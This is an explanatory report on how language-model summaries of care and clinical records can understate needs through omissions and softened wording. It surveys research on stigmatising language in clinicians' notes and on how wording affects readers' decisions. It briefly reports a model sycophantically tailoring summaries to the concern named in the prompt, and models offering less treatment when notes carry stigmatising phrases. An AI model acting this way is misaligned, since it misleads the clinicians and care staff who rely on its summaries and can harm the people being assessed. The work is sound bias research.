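# Detecting subtle shifts of severity and framing in language model summaries

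## How can an accurate summary understate someone's needs?

When a language model summarises a long document, it produces a shorter text, mostly in new sentences. Both the facts included and the words used to describe them affect how serious a person's situation looks. Health and social care staff rely partly on written records when they decide who gets help, how much and how soon. A summary with no false statements can still lead a care manager to think that someone needs less than the full record shows. If that happens more often to women than to men, or to one ethnic group more than another, it can skew who gets care.

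### Where care services use these summaries

One use of language models is to condense existing records. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) notes that electronic care records often span decades, too much for a practitioner to read through, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know what was in them. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, 28% said they used AI to generate chart summaries (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). In Britain, a government programme launched in 2025 includes a tool for hospital discharge summaries (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*).

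The other main use is to draft notes from conversations. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes "AI scribes" as tools that record and transcribe a consultation and produce a summary that staff can add to the patient's record. The NHS, Britain's health service, has told its organisations to set them up "at pace". In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs) who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using one. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), 40% of 598 GPs were using one and another 23% had used one in the past. The two surveys used different samples, so the difference between their figures is not a growth rate. Current users in the later survey used the scribe in an average of 60% of their consultations, according to Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs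 use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026).

Social care has also adopted AI tools quickly. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025, drawing on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) discuss tools that turn a recorded assessment meeting into a standardised template in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. LSE, the London university where Rickman works, has said it remains unclear which models councils are using.

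Public concern has mostly been about plain errors. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient in England who was led to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". Anyone who compares that summary with the test result can see the mistake. Parker suggests that a low-level but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than inaccurate content. This makes sense because no single sentence is wrong.

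### One note, two true summaries

Here is an invented care note.

> 20 April. Mrs Ellis is 84 and lives alone in a first-floor flat. She has Parkinson's disease and type 2 diabetes. She is unable to wash or dress without help. She fell twice in March and broke her wrist the second time. She has lost 6 kg since January. Pain in her left hip wakes her most nights; she told her GP about it, and an X-ray showed severe arthritis. Her daughter visits every Sunday.

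A model might summarise it like this (summary A):

> Mrs Ellis, 84, lives alone and has Parkinson's disease and type 2 diabetes. She is unable to wash or dress without help. She fell twice in March, breaking her wrist, and has lost 6 kg since January. She has severe arthritis in her hip, and pain there wakes her most nights.

Or like this (summary B):

> The note describes the current situation of Mrs Ellis, 84, who has long-term health conditions. She needs help with washing and dressing. Despite recent falls, she continues to live in her flat, and her daughter visits every week. She reports pain in her hip.

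Summary B is only a few words shorter, and the note supports every statement in it. A care manager who read only summary B would still think the person was coping fairly well. The difference arises in six ways.

| Route | Care note | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a fact out | has lost 6 kg since January | (nothing) |
| Replacing a specific fact with a general one | Parkinson's disease and type 2 diabetes | long-term health conditions |
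| Softening a verb | is unable to wash or dress without help | needs help with washing and dressing |
| Adding a reassuring qualifier | fell twice in March and broke her wrist | despite recent falls, she continues to live in her flat |
| Describing the document instead of the person | is 84 and lives alone | the note describes the current situation of Mrs Ellis |
| Reporting a symptom as a mere claim | pain wakes her most nights; X-ray showed severe arthritis | reports pain in her hip |

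General terms and softened verbs have a similar effect. "Long-term health conditions" is true of Mrs Ellis, but it would also be true of someone with mild asthma. "Needs help" could describe someone who cannot wash at all or someone who struggles with buttons. The reader has to guess how serious her needs are, and nothing in summary B indicates that they are severe.

The word "despite" adds no fact, but it implies that Mrs Ellis staying in the flat makes up for the falls, a connection that isn't in the note. The sentence describing the document gives only its topic ("current situation") where it could have given a finding. "Reports" is accurate, since Mrs Ellis did tell her GP about the pain, but because the summary omits the X-ray, an established finding reads like something that still needs checking.

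The routes also combine, as when the "despite" clause leaves out the broken wrist. Rickman had models summarise real care records from a London council and found wording that matches every route in the table except the last. In *Beyond Time Saved*, a viewpoint on evaluating AI scribes, Ekstrom (2026) writes that automated notes tend to fail through omission and "silent restructuring".

Summary A is not neutral either, because it leaves out the daughter's visits. Mentioning them would have made the need look slightly smaller. Any summary changes the impression a little, so it is useful to ask how much, in which direction and for whom.

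### Framing, and four terms for what can go wrong

Researchers in several fields call this kind of effect framing. In the usual definition, given by the political communication scholar Robert Entman in 1993, to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that favours a particular view of the problem and what to do about it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had used the word more narrowly in 1981, for different descriptions of the same outcomes. Most of their subjects preferred a safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but a gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Care summaries involve both senses. Leaving out the weight loss is framing in Entman's sense. Changing "unable" to "needs help" is close to what Tversky and Kahneman studied, except that the softer phrase also carries less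 information.

A framing shift is a change in emphasis, tone or point of view between a source and its summary. A severity shift is a change in how serious the need appears. They often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles and found that AI summaries tend to put clinical information ahead of patients' own stories of their illness. That changes the point of view, but the need could still appear as serious as it did in the source, or even more serious.

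Four more terms recur in this field:

- Faithfulness is the property that the source supports everything in the summary. Its opposite is hallucination, which Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, define as "summary content unsupported by the input".
- Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the summary keeps.
- Inclusion bias is a group difference in which facts or topics a summary includes. Steen and Markert first defined it for people, asking whether a man in a news story is likelier than an equally prominent woman to get a mention, and Rickman extended it to topics such as physical health.
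- Linguistic bias is a group difference in the words used for the same facts.

Summary B is completely faithful to the note, but its coverage is poor. It keeps three of nine facts that a care manager would probably want (living alone, Parkinson's, diabetes, washing and dressing, the falls, the fracture, the weight loss, the night pain, the arthritis), and it weakens all three. The person counting decides whether a weakened fact counts as kept, so a generous count can miss a softened verb.

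All of these terms are defined relative to the source. Steen and Markert explicitly adopt this standard. They expect a summary to reflect its input without amplifying any bias in it, but do not require it to correct that bias. If the social worker who wrote the note had already played down Mrs Ellis's needs, a perfectly accurate summary would repeat the understatement.

### Two quantities: severity shift and group gap

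Suppose an evaluator has some way of scoring how serious a need looks in a text, say from 0 to 10. Call the score sev. The severity shift of one summary is

d = sev(summary) − sev(source)

A negative d means the summary understates the need. If a reader scores the care note at 8 and summary B at 5, then d = −3.

A group gap compares shifts between groups. The difficulty with real records is that women's and men's records describe different people with different needs. Evaluators get round it with a counterfactual pair, two versions of one record that differ only in a stated attribute: Mrs Ellis becomes Mr Ellis, "she" becomes "he", and everything else stays the same. Giving a model such pairs and comparing the outputs is a swap audit. For one pair, the difference between the two shifts is

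d(female) − d(male) = [sev(female summary) − sev(female source)] − [sev(male summary) − sev(male source)]

The two sources describe the same needs, so they should have the same score. The source terms then cancel:

d(female) − d(male) = sev(female summary) − sev(male summary)

The group gap is the average of this over all the pairs:

group gap = mean of [sev(female summary) − sev(male summary)]

Because the source terms cancel, nobody has to score the long source records to estimate the gap, which saves a great deal of work. But the terms cancel only if the scorer gives the same score to source texts that differ only in gender. Rickman tested three automatic sentiment scorers on the source texts and dropped one that did not. With a scorer like that, the scorer's bias would be mistaken for the model's.

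The shift and the gap are separate facts about a model, and neither can replace the other. In the invented example below, the source record scores 8 for both the woman and the man.

| Model | Woman's summary | Man's summary | Average shift | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Q | 7 | 9 | 0 | −2 |
| R | 5 | 8 | −1.5 | −3 |

Model P understates everyone's needs, as expected when the cause has nothing to do with who the person is. Fitting a long record into four sentences means leaving out facts and making specific terms more general, for Mr Ellis as much as for Mrs Ellis. A swap audit would find nothing wrong with model P, even though everyone whose record it summarises might get less help than they need.

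Model Q has the reverse problem. The woman's summary is one point too low in severity and the man's is one point too high, so an evaluator who averaged the differences between summaries and sources would find no shift. This can happen when a model's wording depends on gender cues in the text. Rickman notes that models can reproduce and even amplify biases in their training data. A learned association between gender and certain words could lower the severity for one group and raise it for the other.

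The gap also doesn't show the direction of the error. A gap of −2 could mean that the model plays down women's needs, exaggerates men's, or does both. Telling these apart requires going back to the source and computing d for each group.

### The argument that accuracy is not enough

In a viewpoint article published online by the medical journal JAMA in January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made the best-known case for judging clinical summaries on more than accuracy. They wrote that no comprehensive standards existed for such summaries beyond a general recognition that they should be "consistently accurate and concise", as quoted in the University of Maryland School of Medicine's announcement.

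The researchers start from the fact that a record has many accurate summaries. There is no single correct choice of which data to include or how to order them, and language models are probabilistic, so their summaries vary. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reports the researchers' argument that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions", whether or not anyone intends it. If so, two equally accurate summaries may differ in safety.

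EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes what happened when Goodman gave ChatGPT-4 a small sample of de-identified clinical documents. Identical prompts on identical discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways when the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack rather than pneumonia. The authors attributed this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. Another summary contained an actual error. The chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the model added "fever", a single word that could tip a doctor towards diagnosing pneumonia.

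This is thin evidence. The commentary gives a handful of examples, and it does not compare groups of patients or measure whether any doctor decided differently. Goodman herself said that finding out how varied summaries affect care "requires clinical studies". But the variation between identical runs matters for measurement, because if the same record can yield two different summaries, a single difference between Mrs Ellis's summary and Mr Ellis's does not show that gender caused it. An evaluator first has to measure the noise floor, which is how much summaries differ when a model runs again on the same input, and then show that the gap between groups is larger than that variation would produce by chance.

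The authors asked for standards that cover more than accuracy, including stress tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors. They also wanted clinical testing of summarising tools before wide release, and clearer rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They expected many of these tools to fall outside the FDA's oversight of medical devices because they produce general text rather than a specific prediction or a numerical estimate of disease.

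In January 2026, the FDA instead relaxed key requirements for clinical decision support tools, as Goodman and Morgan (2026) report in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. Britain's medicines and devices regulator had not classified AI scribes as medical devices by the end of August 2026, according to Stanciuc. Published testing has not made up for this lack of regulation. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics and found that none systematically compared the content of AI-written notes with human ones or broke results down by patients' language or demographic group. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, was the only reviewer, and warns that health systems may have run such tests without publishing them.

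## What have studies of clinical notes found about the language used for different groups?

Evaluations of AI summaries rarely compare groups of patients, but many studies of clinicians' notes have done so, mostly in American hospitals. These studies have usually looked for stigmatising language, which is wording that casts doubt on, blames or belittles the person described.

These studies start with a taxonomy (a set of categories with examples) or a list of words, and search a large set of notes for matches. Many also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled sentences, to discard matches that aren't negative about the patient. A regression then estimates how much more likely the wording is to appear in one group's notes than in another's, holding constant recorded traits such as age, insurance and diagnosis.

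### Taxonomies and word lists

Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, built a taxonomy that later studies often cite. They read 600 notes from an internal medicine clinic and marked every passage that seemed to carry a feeling about the patient, without fixing any categories in advance. The negative passages fell into five groups:

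- questioning the patient's credibility ("He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him")
- disapproving of the patient's reasoning or self-care
- stereotyping by race or class, usually by quoting the patient's dialect or grammar
- portraying the patient as difficult
- stressing the doctor's authority ("I have instructed him to")

Park and colleagues found six categories of positive language: compliments, approval, the doctor's own warm feelings, personal details, shared decisions, and explanations that reduce blame. The same kind of fact can be worded positively or negatively. A patient who "had neglected to refill" her blood pressure medication sounds careless, while one who stopped taking iron "because it makes her constipated" sounds sensible. The study did not compare groups of patients, and 80% of the people in its sample were Black.

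Word lists are easier to apply to millions of notes, but researchers disagree about what belongs on them. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lists and found 321 distinct terms. Only 45 appeared on more than one list, and only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" appeared on all four. Two studies of "stigmatising language" may therefore be counting largely different words, so comparing their percentages directly makes little sense.

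### Notes about Black and white patients

The best-known study, *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022), analysed 40,113 history and physical notes from 18,459 patients in Chicago. These notes record why a patient came, their medical background and the plan for treatment. The researchers searched for 15 descriptors, such as "agitated", "resist" and "noncompliant". They used 6,818 hand-labelled sentences to train and test a classifier that separated negative uses from positive uses and from irrelevant ones such as "non-adherent bandage".

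The odds of having a negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model adjusted for age, sex, insurance, marital status, language, other illnesses and care setting, among other factors. Excluding patients with delirium, substance use or other mental health diagnoses gave a similar odds ratio of 2.88. The absolute difference was about 5.6 extra negative notes per 100 patients.

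Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found a smaller difference at another academic hospital. They searched 48,651 admission notes from 2018 for words drawn from published guidance on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain. By their count, 2.5% of the notes contained stigmatising language, and notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain it than notes about white patients (0.15 to 1.18). The difference was larger among patients with diabetes (2.11 points) and among those with substance use disorder (2.16 points).

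When they repeated the analysis with the neutral alternatives that the guidance recommends, the racial pattern disappeared. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because notes about Black patients discuss these conditions more. The 2.5% figure is hard to interpret because the article's word counts include 25,899 uses of "failure", far too many for the 1,197 notes that reportedly contain any listed term.

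The largest study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), examined only whether clinicians seemed to believe their patients. It covered 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in a five-hospital health system. Some of the terms it analysed cast doubt on a patient's sincerity ("claims", "insists", "malingering"), and others on their competence, such as "poor historian", medical slang for someone who gives an unclear account of their illness. A classifier had to keep "he insists he has stopped drinking" and discard "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the man sound demanding but not dishonest.

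Fewer than 1% of notes contained language that undermined the patient's credibility. The odds of such language were 55% higher for Black patients than for white patients before adjustment, 46% higher after adjustment for demographics, and 29% higher after further adjustment for diagnoses, department and type of clinician. The adjusted odds of supportive language, such as "good historian", were 18% lower for Black patients. Sun and colleagues point out that inequality also affects insurance and illness, so controlling for them can hide part of the disparity.

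### Where the pattern changes

The direction is fairly consistent for Black patients in these three studies, but not for every minority group or kind of wording. In the credibility study, notes about Asian patients had lower odds of undermining language and higher odds of supportive language than notes about white patients. There was no overall difference for Hispanic patients, but clinicians questioned their sincerity less and their competence more. Terms about drug-seeking were less common for Black patients than for everyone else. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these terms because they know the stereotype.

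Positive and negative language can also both be more common in notes about the same group. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) studied 18,646 patients admitted to give birth at two hospitals. Black patients had 16% higher odds of stigmatising language than white patients after adjustment for demographics and details of the birth, and 20% higher odds of positive language. A single score for overall tone could average these out and show almost no difference between the groups. The records lacked race or ethnicity for 45% of patients, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

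The evidence on gender is weaker. Himmelstein and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women overall, but slightly less stigmatising language about women among patients with substance use disorder. In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) found 25% more doubt markers (words such as "claimed" or "allegedly") per intensive care note for men than for women, whereas earlier studies had found more doubt about women. Walker and colleagues suggest that alcohol and drug problems among male intensive care patients might explain the reversal. In mental health records, *Words Matter* found no significant association between negative language and either gender or ethnicity.

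Walker and colleagues found larger differences by insurance than by race. Patients with government-run insurance had stigmatising labels at 2.46 times the rate of privately insured patients, while Black patients had them at 1.16 times the rate of white patients. The published formula includes only one patient trait at a time, so these ratios don't separate the effect of insurance from that of race or illness. Social workers used doubt markers at more than five times the rate of physicians. This is relevant to care records, although social workers may have more reason to record what one person alleges about another.

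A patient's diagnosis can affect the language in their notes as much as their ethnicity does. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, which doctors often treat with opioids, and most US patients are Black. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) used the Chicago records to compare 243 people who had the disease with several groups who did not. The odds ratios below are for sickle cell patients relative to each group.

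| Comparison group, all without sickle cell disease | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 2.46 | 1.62 to 3.73 |
| Patients with chronic pain | 1.96 | 1.18 to 3.27 |
| Patients with opioid use disorder | 0.76 | 0.42 to 1.38 |
| Non-Black patients with neither condition | 14.26 | 5.92 to 34.36 |

Notes about sickle cell patients thus resembled notes about people with an opioid addiction, even though only 35% of the sickle cell patients had that diagnosis. Wesevich and colleagues think clinicians confuse opioid treatment with opioid addiction. Among Black patients only, those with sickle cell disease still had about twice the odds of those with chronic pain, so race alone cannot explain the difference. Black patients with sickle cell disease had about half the odds of those with opioid use disorder. Walker and colleagues found no significant effect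 of sickle cell disease, but their study included only 25 patients with the disease.

### AI drafts and the clinicians who edit them

AI scribes now write many first drafts of clinical notes, and the clinicians who review them are supposed to catch any problems. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians catch stigmatising terms. They used notes from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, which piloted two commercial scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. They searched for 251 terms in 66,297 AI-drafted sections and in the versions that clinicians signed.

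At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed all listed terms from 2,371 sections and introduced them to 4,074 sections that had none. In total, they removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253. More than three quarters of the draft sections that contained a listed term kept all of them.

This is a poor result for human review, but it doesn't show that the edited notes were more insulting. "Control" and "believes" made up over half of all the matches in the drafts, and "control" can be neutral, as in a sentence about keeping blood sugar under control. The word clinicians added most often was "states", which may only record who said something. "Apparently" came second, with 853 additions, and is more worrying because it often signals doubt. Clinicians were probably not editing with this kind of wording in mind. Zhou and colleagues did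 not break the results down by patient group, so the results don't show whether the edits widened or narrowed any gap.

Reviewing a summary is even harder than reviewing a scribe's draft. A doctor who edits a draft was in the room and may notice a missing symptom, but a care manager reading a summary of twenty years of records has no memory of the visits to check it against. The summary is meant to spare the care manager from reading the records, but finding an omission would require reading them.

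### How accurate are the detectors?

Searching for biased language with word lists produces many false alarms. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) extracted passages around listed terms and asked clinicians to judge them in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*. The clinicians called 54% of the passages from birth notes neutral, and 60% of those from another hospital's discharge summaries. "Difficult" was harmless in "a difficult extraction" during a birth but stigmatising in "a difficult historian".

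Language models can use that context. Researchers either prompt a model with instructions and perhaps some examples, or fine-tune it by training it further on labelled text. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches with a word list for finding stigmatising language about addiction in intensive care notes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases the detector finds. A perfect score is 1.

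| Detector | Study | F1 on the original test set | F1 at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Sethi and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Prompted model (8 billion parameters) | Sethi and colleagues | 0.89 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned model (8 billion parameters) | Sethi and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Best prompted model (70 billion parameters) | Landi and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned model (345 million parameters) | Landi and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.66 |

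Fine-tuned models do best on text similar to their training data, and both lose much of their advantage on other text. Landi and colleagues attribute this to the change of medical specialty, since the same word can be routine in one department and an insult in another. In the addiction study, the main cause was that stigmatising notes were rare at the second hospital, where they made up only 0.72% of notes, compared with half of the original test set. On a balanced sample from that hospital, the fine-tuned model scored 0.98.

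The 0.76 also overstates performance on stigmatising notes, because it averages the scores for stigmatising and clean notes. Almost every note was clean, so the clean score must have been close to 1, which puts the score for stigmatising notes at roughly 0.5.

Smaller models given only a prompt did worse. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two Llama models in 12 configurations. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 70%, on a set where guessing would give about 50%. The most accurate configuration caught 94% of stigmatising notes but also flagged 53% of the clean ones. If 2.5% of notes were stigmatising, it would flag about 5,360 notes in every 10,000, and only 235 of them would be stigmatising. The models had 3 and 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

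Xavier and colleagues found that the models often mistook neutral descriptions of complex illness or complications for judgemental language. Anyone who used such a detector to clean up summaries could remove evidence of serious need. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* warns that clinicians themselves might leave out relevant details to avoid setting off the detector.

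### What carries over to summaries

The taxonomies carry over well to summaries that language models write, and *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) already applies one to them. Raters check the original note for stigmatising language, then check the summary. Checking both separates wording that the model copied from wording that it introduced. Under the instrument's guidance, for example, "She is not tolerating oxygen" is preferable to "She is refusing to wear oxygen" because the second version blames her.

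The positive categories are also worth coding, because praise can make a need look smaller. One compliment that Park and colleagues collected describes a patient with "a physical/mental robustness that belies her age". In a summary, that phrase could lead someone deciding on home care to underestimate how much help she needs.

The study designs are less useful, because real notes about different groups describe different patients. Suppose Black patients in Chicago more often struggled to afford their medicines. Their notes would then record more missed doses, and "noncompliant" would appear more often even if every doctor chose words in the same way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but add that using the word still blames patients for things they can't control. Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income. Regression can adjust only for what someone recorded, and the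 diagnosis codes depend on what clinicians wrote. An evaluator of a summarising model can avoid the problem by running a swap audit.

A list of insulting words will also miss a polite understatement. Summary B of Mrs Ellis's care note contains none of the 15 Chicago descriptors, the terms in the admission-note study or the credibility terms. The closest phrase is "reports pain in her hip", but Beach and colleagues deliberately left out such verbs because they often imply no doubt. The summary also omits her weight loss, which a word search cannot detect. In the admission notes, stigmatising language was more common when diabetes was more severe, so a summary that understated the illness by leaving out its complications might even contain fewer stigmatising terms than the record.

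*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* comes closer to measuring understatement. It analysed the language of 1.8 million critical care notes and found that physicians paid less attention to the negative experiences of Black and Asian patients than to those of white patients. The problem with summary B is much more like this inattention to suffering than like an insult. But the analysis relied only on the notes, so it could not show whether physicians left suffering out or had less of it to record.

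## Does wording change the decision of whoever reads it?

Differences in how summaries describe different groups matter for care only if readers act on them. People generally do respond to wording, and *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Tversky and Kahneman's framing effect has held up in many replications. But care staff have training and often other information, so experiments that give readers different versions of one patient's record provide more useful evidence.

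### Trainee doctors reading stigmatising notes

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers at a large urban teaching hospital in the United States randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents (doctors still in training) to read one of two notes they had written. Both notes described the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department in severe pain. In the neutral note, he "still has 10/10 pain" and is not tolerating his oxygen mask. In the other, which used stigmatising phrases from real records at the hospital, he insists that his pain is "still a 10" and refuses the mask.

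Everyone then answered seven questions about their attitude to the patient. The roughly 180 residents also picked his first dose of painkiller, read a nurse's entry from an hour later, and picked a next step. The researchers combined the two choices into a score for how intensively each resident treated the pain.

| Measure | Possible range | Neutral note | Stigmatising note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, everyone | 7 to 35 | 25.1 | 20.3 |
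| Attitude, students | 7 to 35 | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| Attitude, residents | 7 to 35 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| Pain treatment, residents | 2 to 7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). These figures come from a correction the journal issued in October 2018, and the abstract still shows the older, slightly higher ones. A gap of 0.6 in pain treatment would result if six in ten residents chose an option one step weaker.

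Of the participants who read the stigmatising note, 45% still thought its author felt neutral or positive about the patient. Many could point to the loaded phrases when asked, which suggests that people can notice this wording but often don't unless prompted.

The experiment was limited to one hospital, 54% of the people invited took part, and they chose from fixed options for a hypothetical patient. The two notes differed in about 20 places, so the effect of a typical real note is probably smaller. The design also can't show which phrases mattered.

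A later trial with a different illness found a small effect. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, randomised 366 medical students to read a neutral or stigmatising account of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatising version chose less effective treatments, but the wording explained only about 1.3% of the variation in their choices. Students who had learned more about addiction chose better treatments, although their attitudes to such patients were no more positive.

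### Language models reading the same kind of note

Language models now read clinical notes too, and some suggest what to do next. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions that attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a chronic pain condition that no lab test can confirm). They then swapped in up to 21 stigmatising phrases. Seven cast doubt on the patient, seven blamed the patient, and seven were demeaning in other ways, such as "narcotic dependent".

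Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained 1, 4 or 7 phrases of a single type, and five contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 phrases from the whole pool. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race in 128 combinations, which gave 1,920 texts per condition.

The model chose one of four treatment options. The least responsive option scored 0, the two intermediate ones scored 50 and the most comprehensive scored 100. For example, for a patient with obesity and knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering an MRI scan or referring to a surgeon scored 50, and doing both scored 100. The score measures how much care the model offers, which isn't quite the same as whether its choice is right.

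All nine models tended to offer less when the note contained stigmatising language. A single phrase produced a statistically significant change, and scores fell further as the number of phrases rose. Phrases that cast doubt lowered treatment scores the most. The drop was largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because the note contains few objective findings to counter the doubt. However, each condition had only one underlying note, so the results may depend on how those four notes were written.

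The models also filled in a ten-question version of the attitude scale as if they were the clinician, and their scores fell in every condition. I would not read much into this as a measure of attitude, because some of the questions ask how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort or ignore medical advice. A note describing the patient as noncompliant is evidence about that.

Wording had a far larger effect than the patient's demographic details. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of bias in medical AI is shifting from overt demographic prejudice to wording. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares the effect of up to 21 deliberately hostile phrases with that of changing a few identifying details. It also keeps the rest of the note the same when those details change, so it can't show whether a model would write differently about a woman and a man.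 If a model did, its wording could lead a reader to offer the woman less care, even if the reader paid no attention to gender.

The researchers kept vital signs and lab results identical, but some of their substitutions changed other facts:

| Neutral note | Stigmatising note | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| "about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "in our ED frequently" | The number of crises is gone |
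| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | It happens more often, and he runs out |
| "limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort" | Pain is no longer the reason he can't move his knee |

An unbiased doctor might prescribe differently for someone who often runs out of oxycodone early. The sickle cell note shares many phrases with the one from 2018, so the same problem probably affects the experiment on trainees.

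Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies, each on the model that had done worst for a given condition. In one, they raised the model's reasoning effort so that it worked through the case at greater length before answering. This reduced the drop in treatment scores but didn't remove it, and it helped much less when the note was full of stigmatising phrases. In the other, they had the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from its own rewrite. This worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

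The researchers infer that models struggle to identify stigmatising language that still influences them. Lost information may be part of the explanation. The model was told to add nothing when rewriting, and no rewrite of "poor effort" can recover the discomfort mentioned in the neutral note. Anyone repairing summary B of Mrs Ellis's care note without the original would have the same difficulty.

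### Readers who get a summary instead of the original

Summary B contains no hostile wording, so experiments with actual summaries are more relevant here. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient in a conversation about each of 100 short case descriptions, then turn the patient's answers into a summary. The human readers were 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three students read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case. They answered three yes-or-no questions: should the patient self-manage at home, should the patient come in, and does the patient need a test, referral or other medical resource?

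When the students read summaries instead of the original descriptions, their recommendations of self-management rose by more than 30% and those of medical resources fell by 20%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points. The students also recommended fewer visits. Four language models answered the same questions, and their average answers hardly changed. On self-management, the students' majority view matched the models' for 90% of the original cases but only 64% of the summarised ones. An evaluator who used these models as stand-ins for human readers would have missed the shift in the students' recommendations.

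The students also reversed individual recommendations more often than the models did, but this is weaker evidence. Different students read the two versions, and they often disagreed with one another, especially about the summaries. Many recommendations would have changed even if both groups had read the same text.

Gourabathina and colleagues checked whether poor summaries explained the shift. Summaries that kept more of the original's words were weakly associated with more self-management (r = 0.17) and fewer recommended visits (r = −0.24), the opposite of what we would expect if poor summaries were the cause. Length doesn't explain the shift either, since the summaries averaged 85 words and the originals 96. The researchers suggest that a summary can score well on overlap measures and still obscure or play down clinically important details.

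In one of their examples, the original describes a 45-year-old man with a rash on his face. Moisturiser helps, but the flaking returns within days, and the doctor finds greasy yellow scale on examination. The summary omits his age and the returning flakiness. It begins "A patient reports" and presents the scale the doctor saw as something the patient described, much as Mrs Ellis's arthritis became "reports pain in her hip".

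This happened partly because GPT-4 summarised a simulated patient's answers and never saw the doctor's findings directly. A tool that summarises the record itself might lose less information. The experiment therefore shows that readers can recommend less care after reading a model-written version of a case, but it can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing facts.

Another part of the study changed the patient's gender and found that the models' decisions were less stable than the students'. It measured stability with mutual information, which is how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. A model that always answered "no" would score zero, the lowest possible value, even though its answer never changed. The models almost never recommended self-management, so a low score on that question doesn't show that gender affected their decisions.

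### Shoppers and search users

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes another experiment, in which 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them written by language models. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

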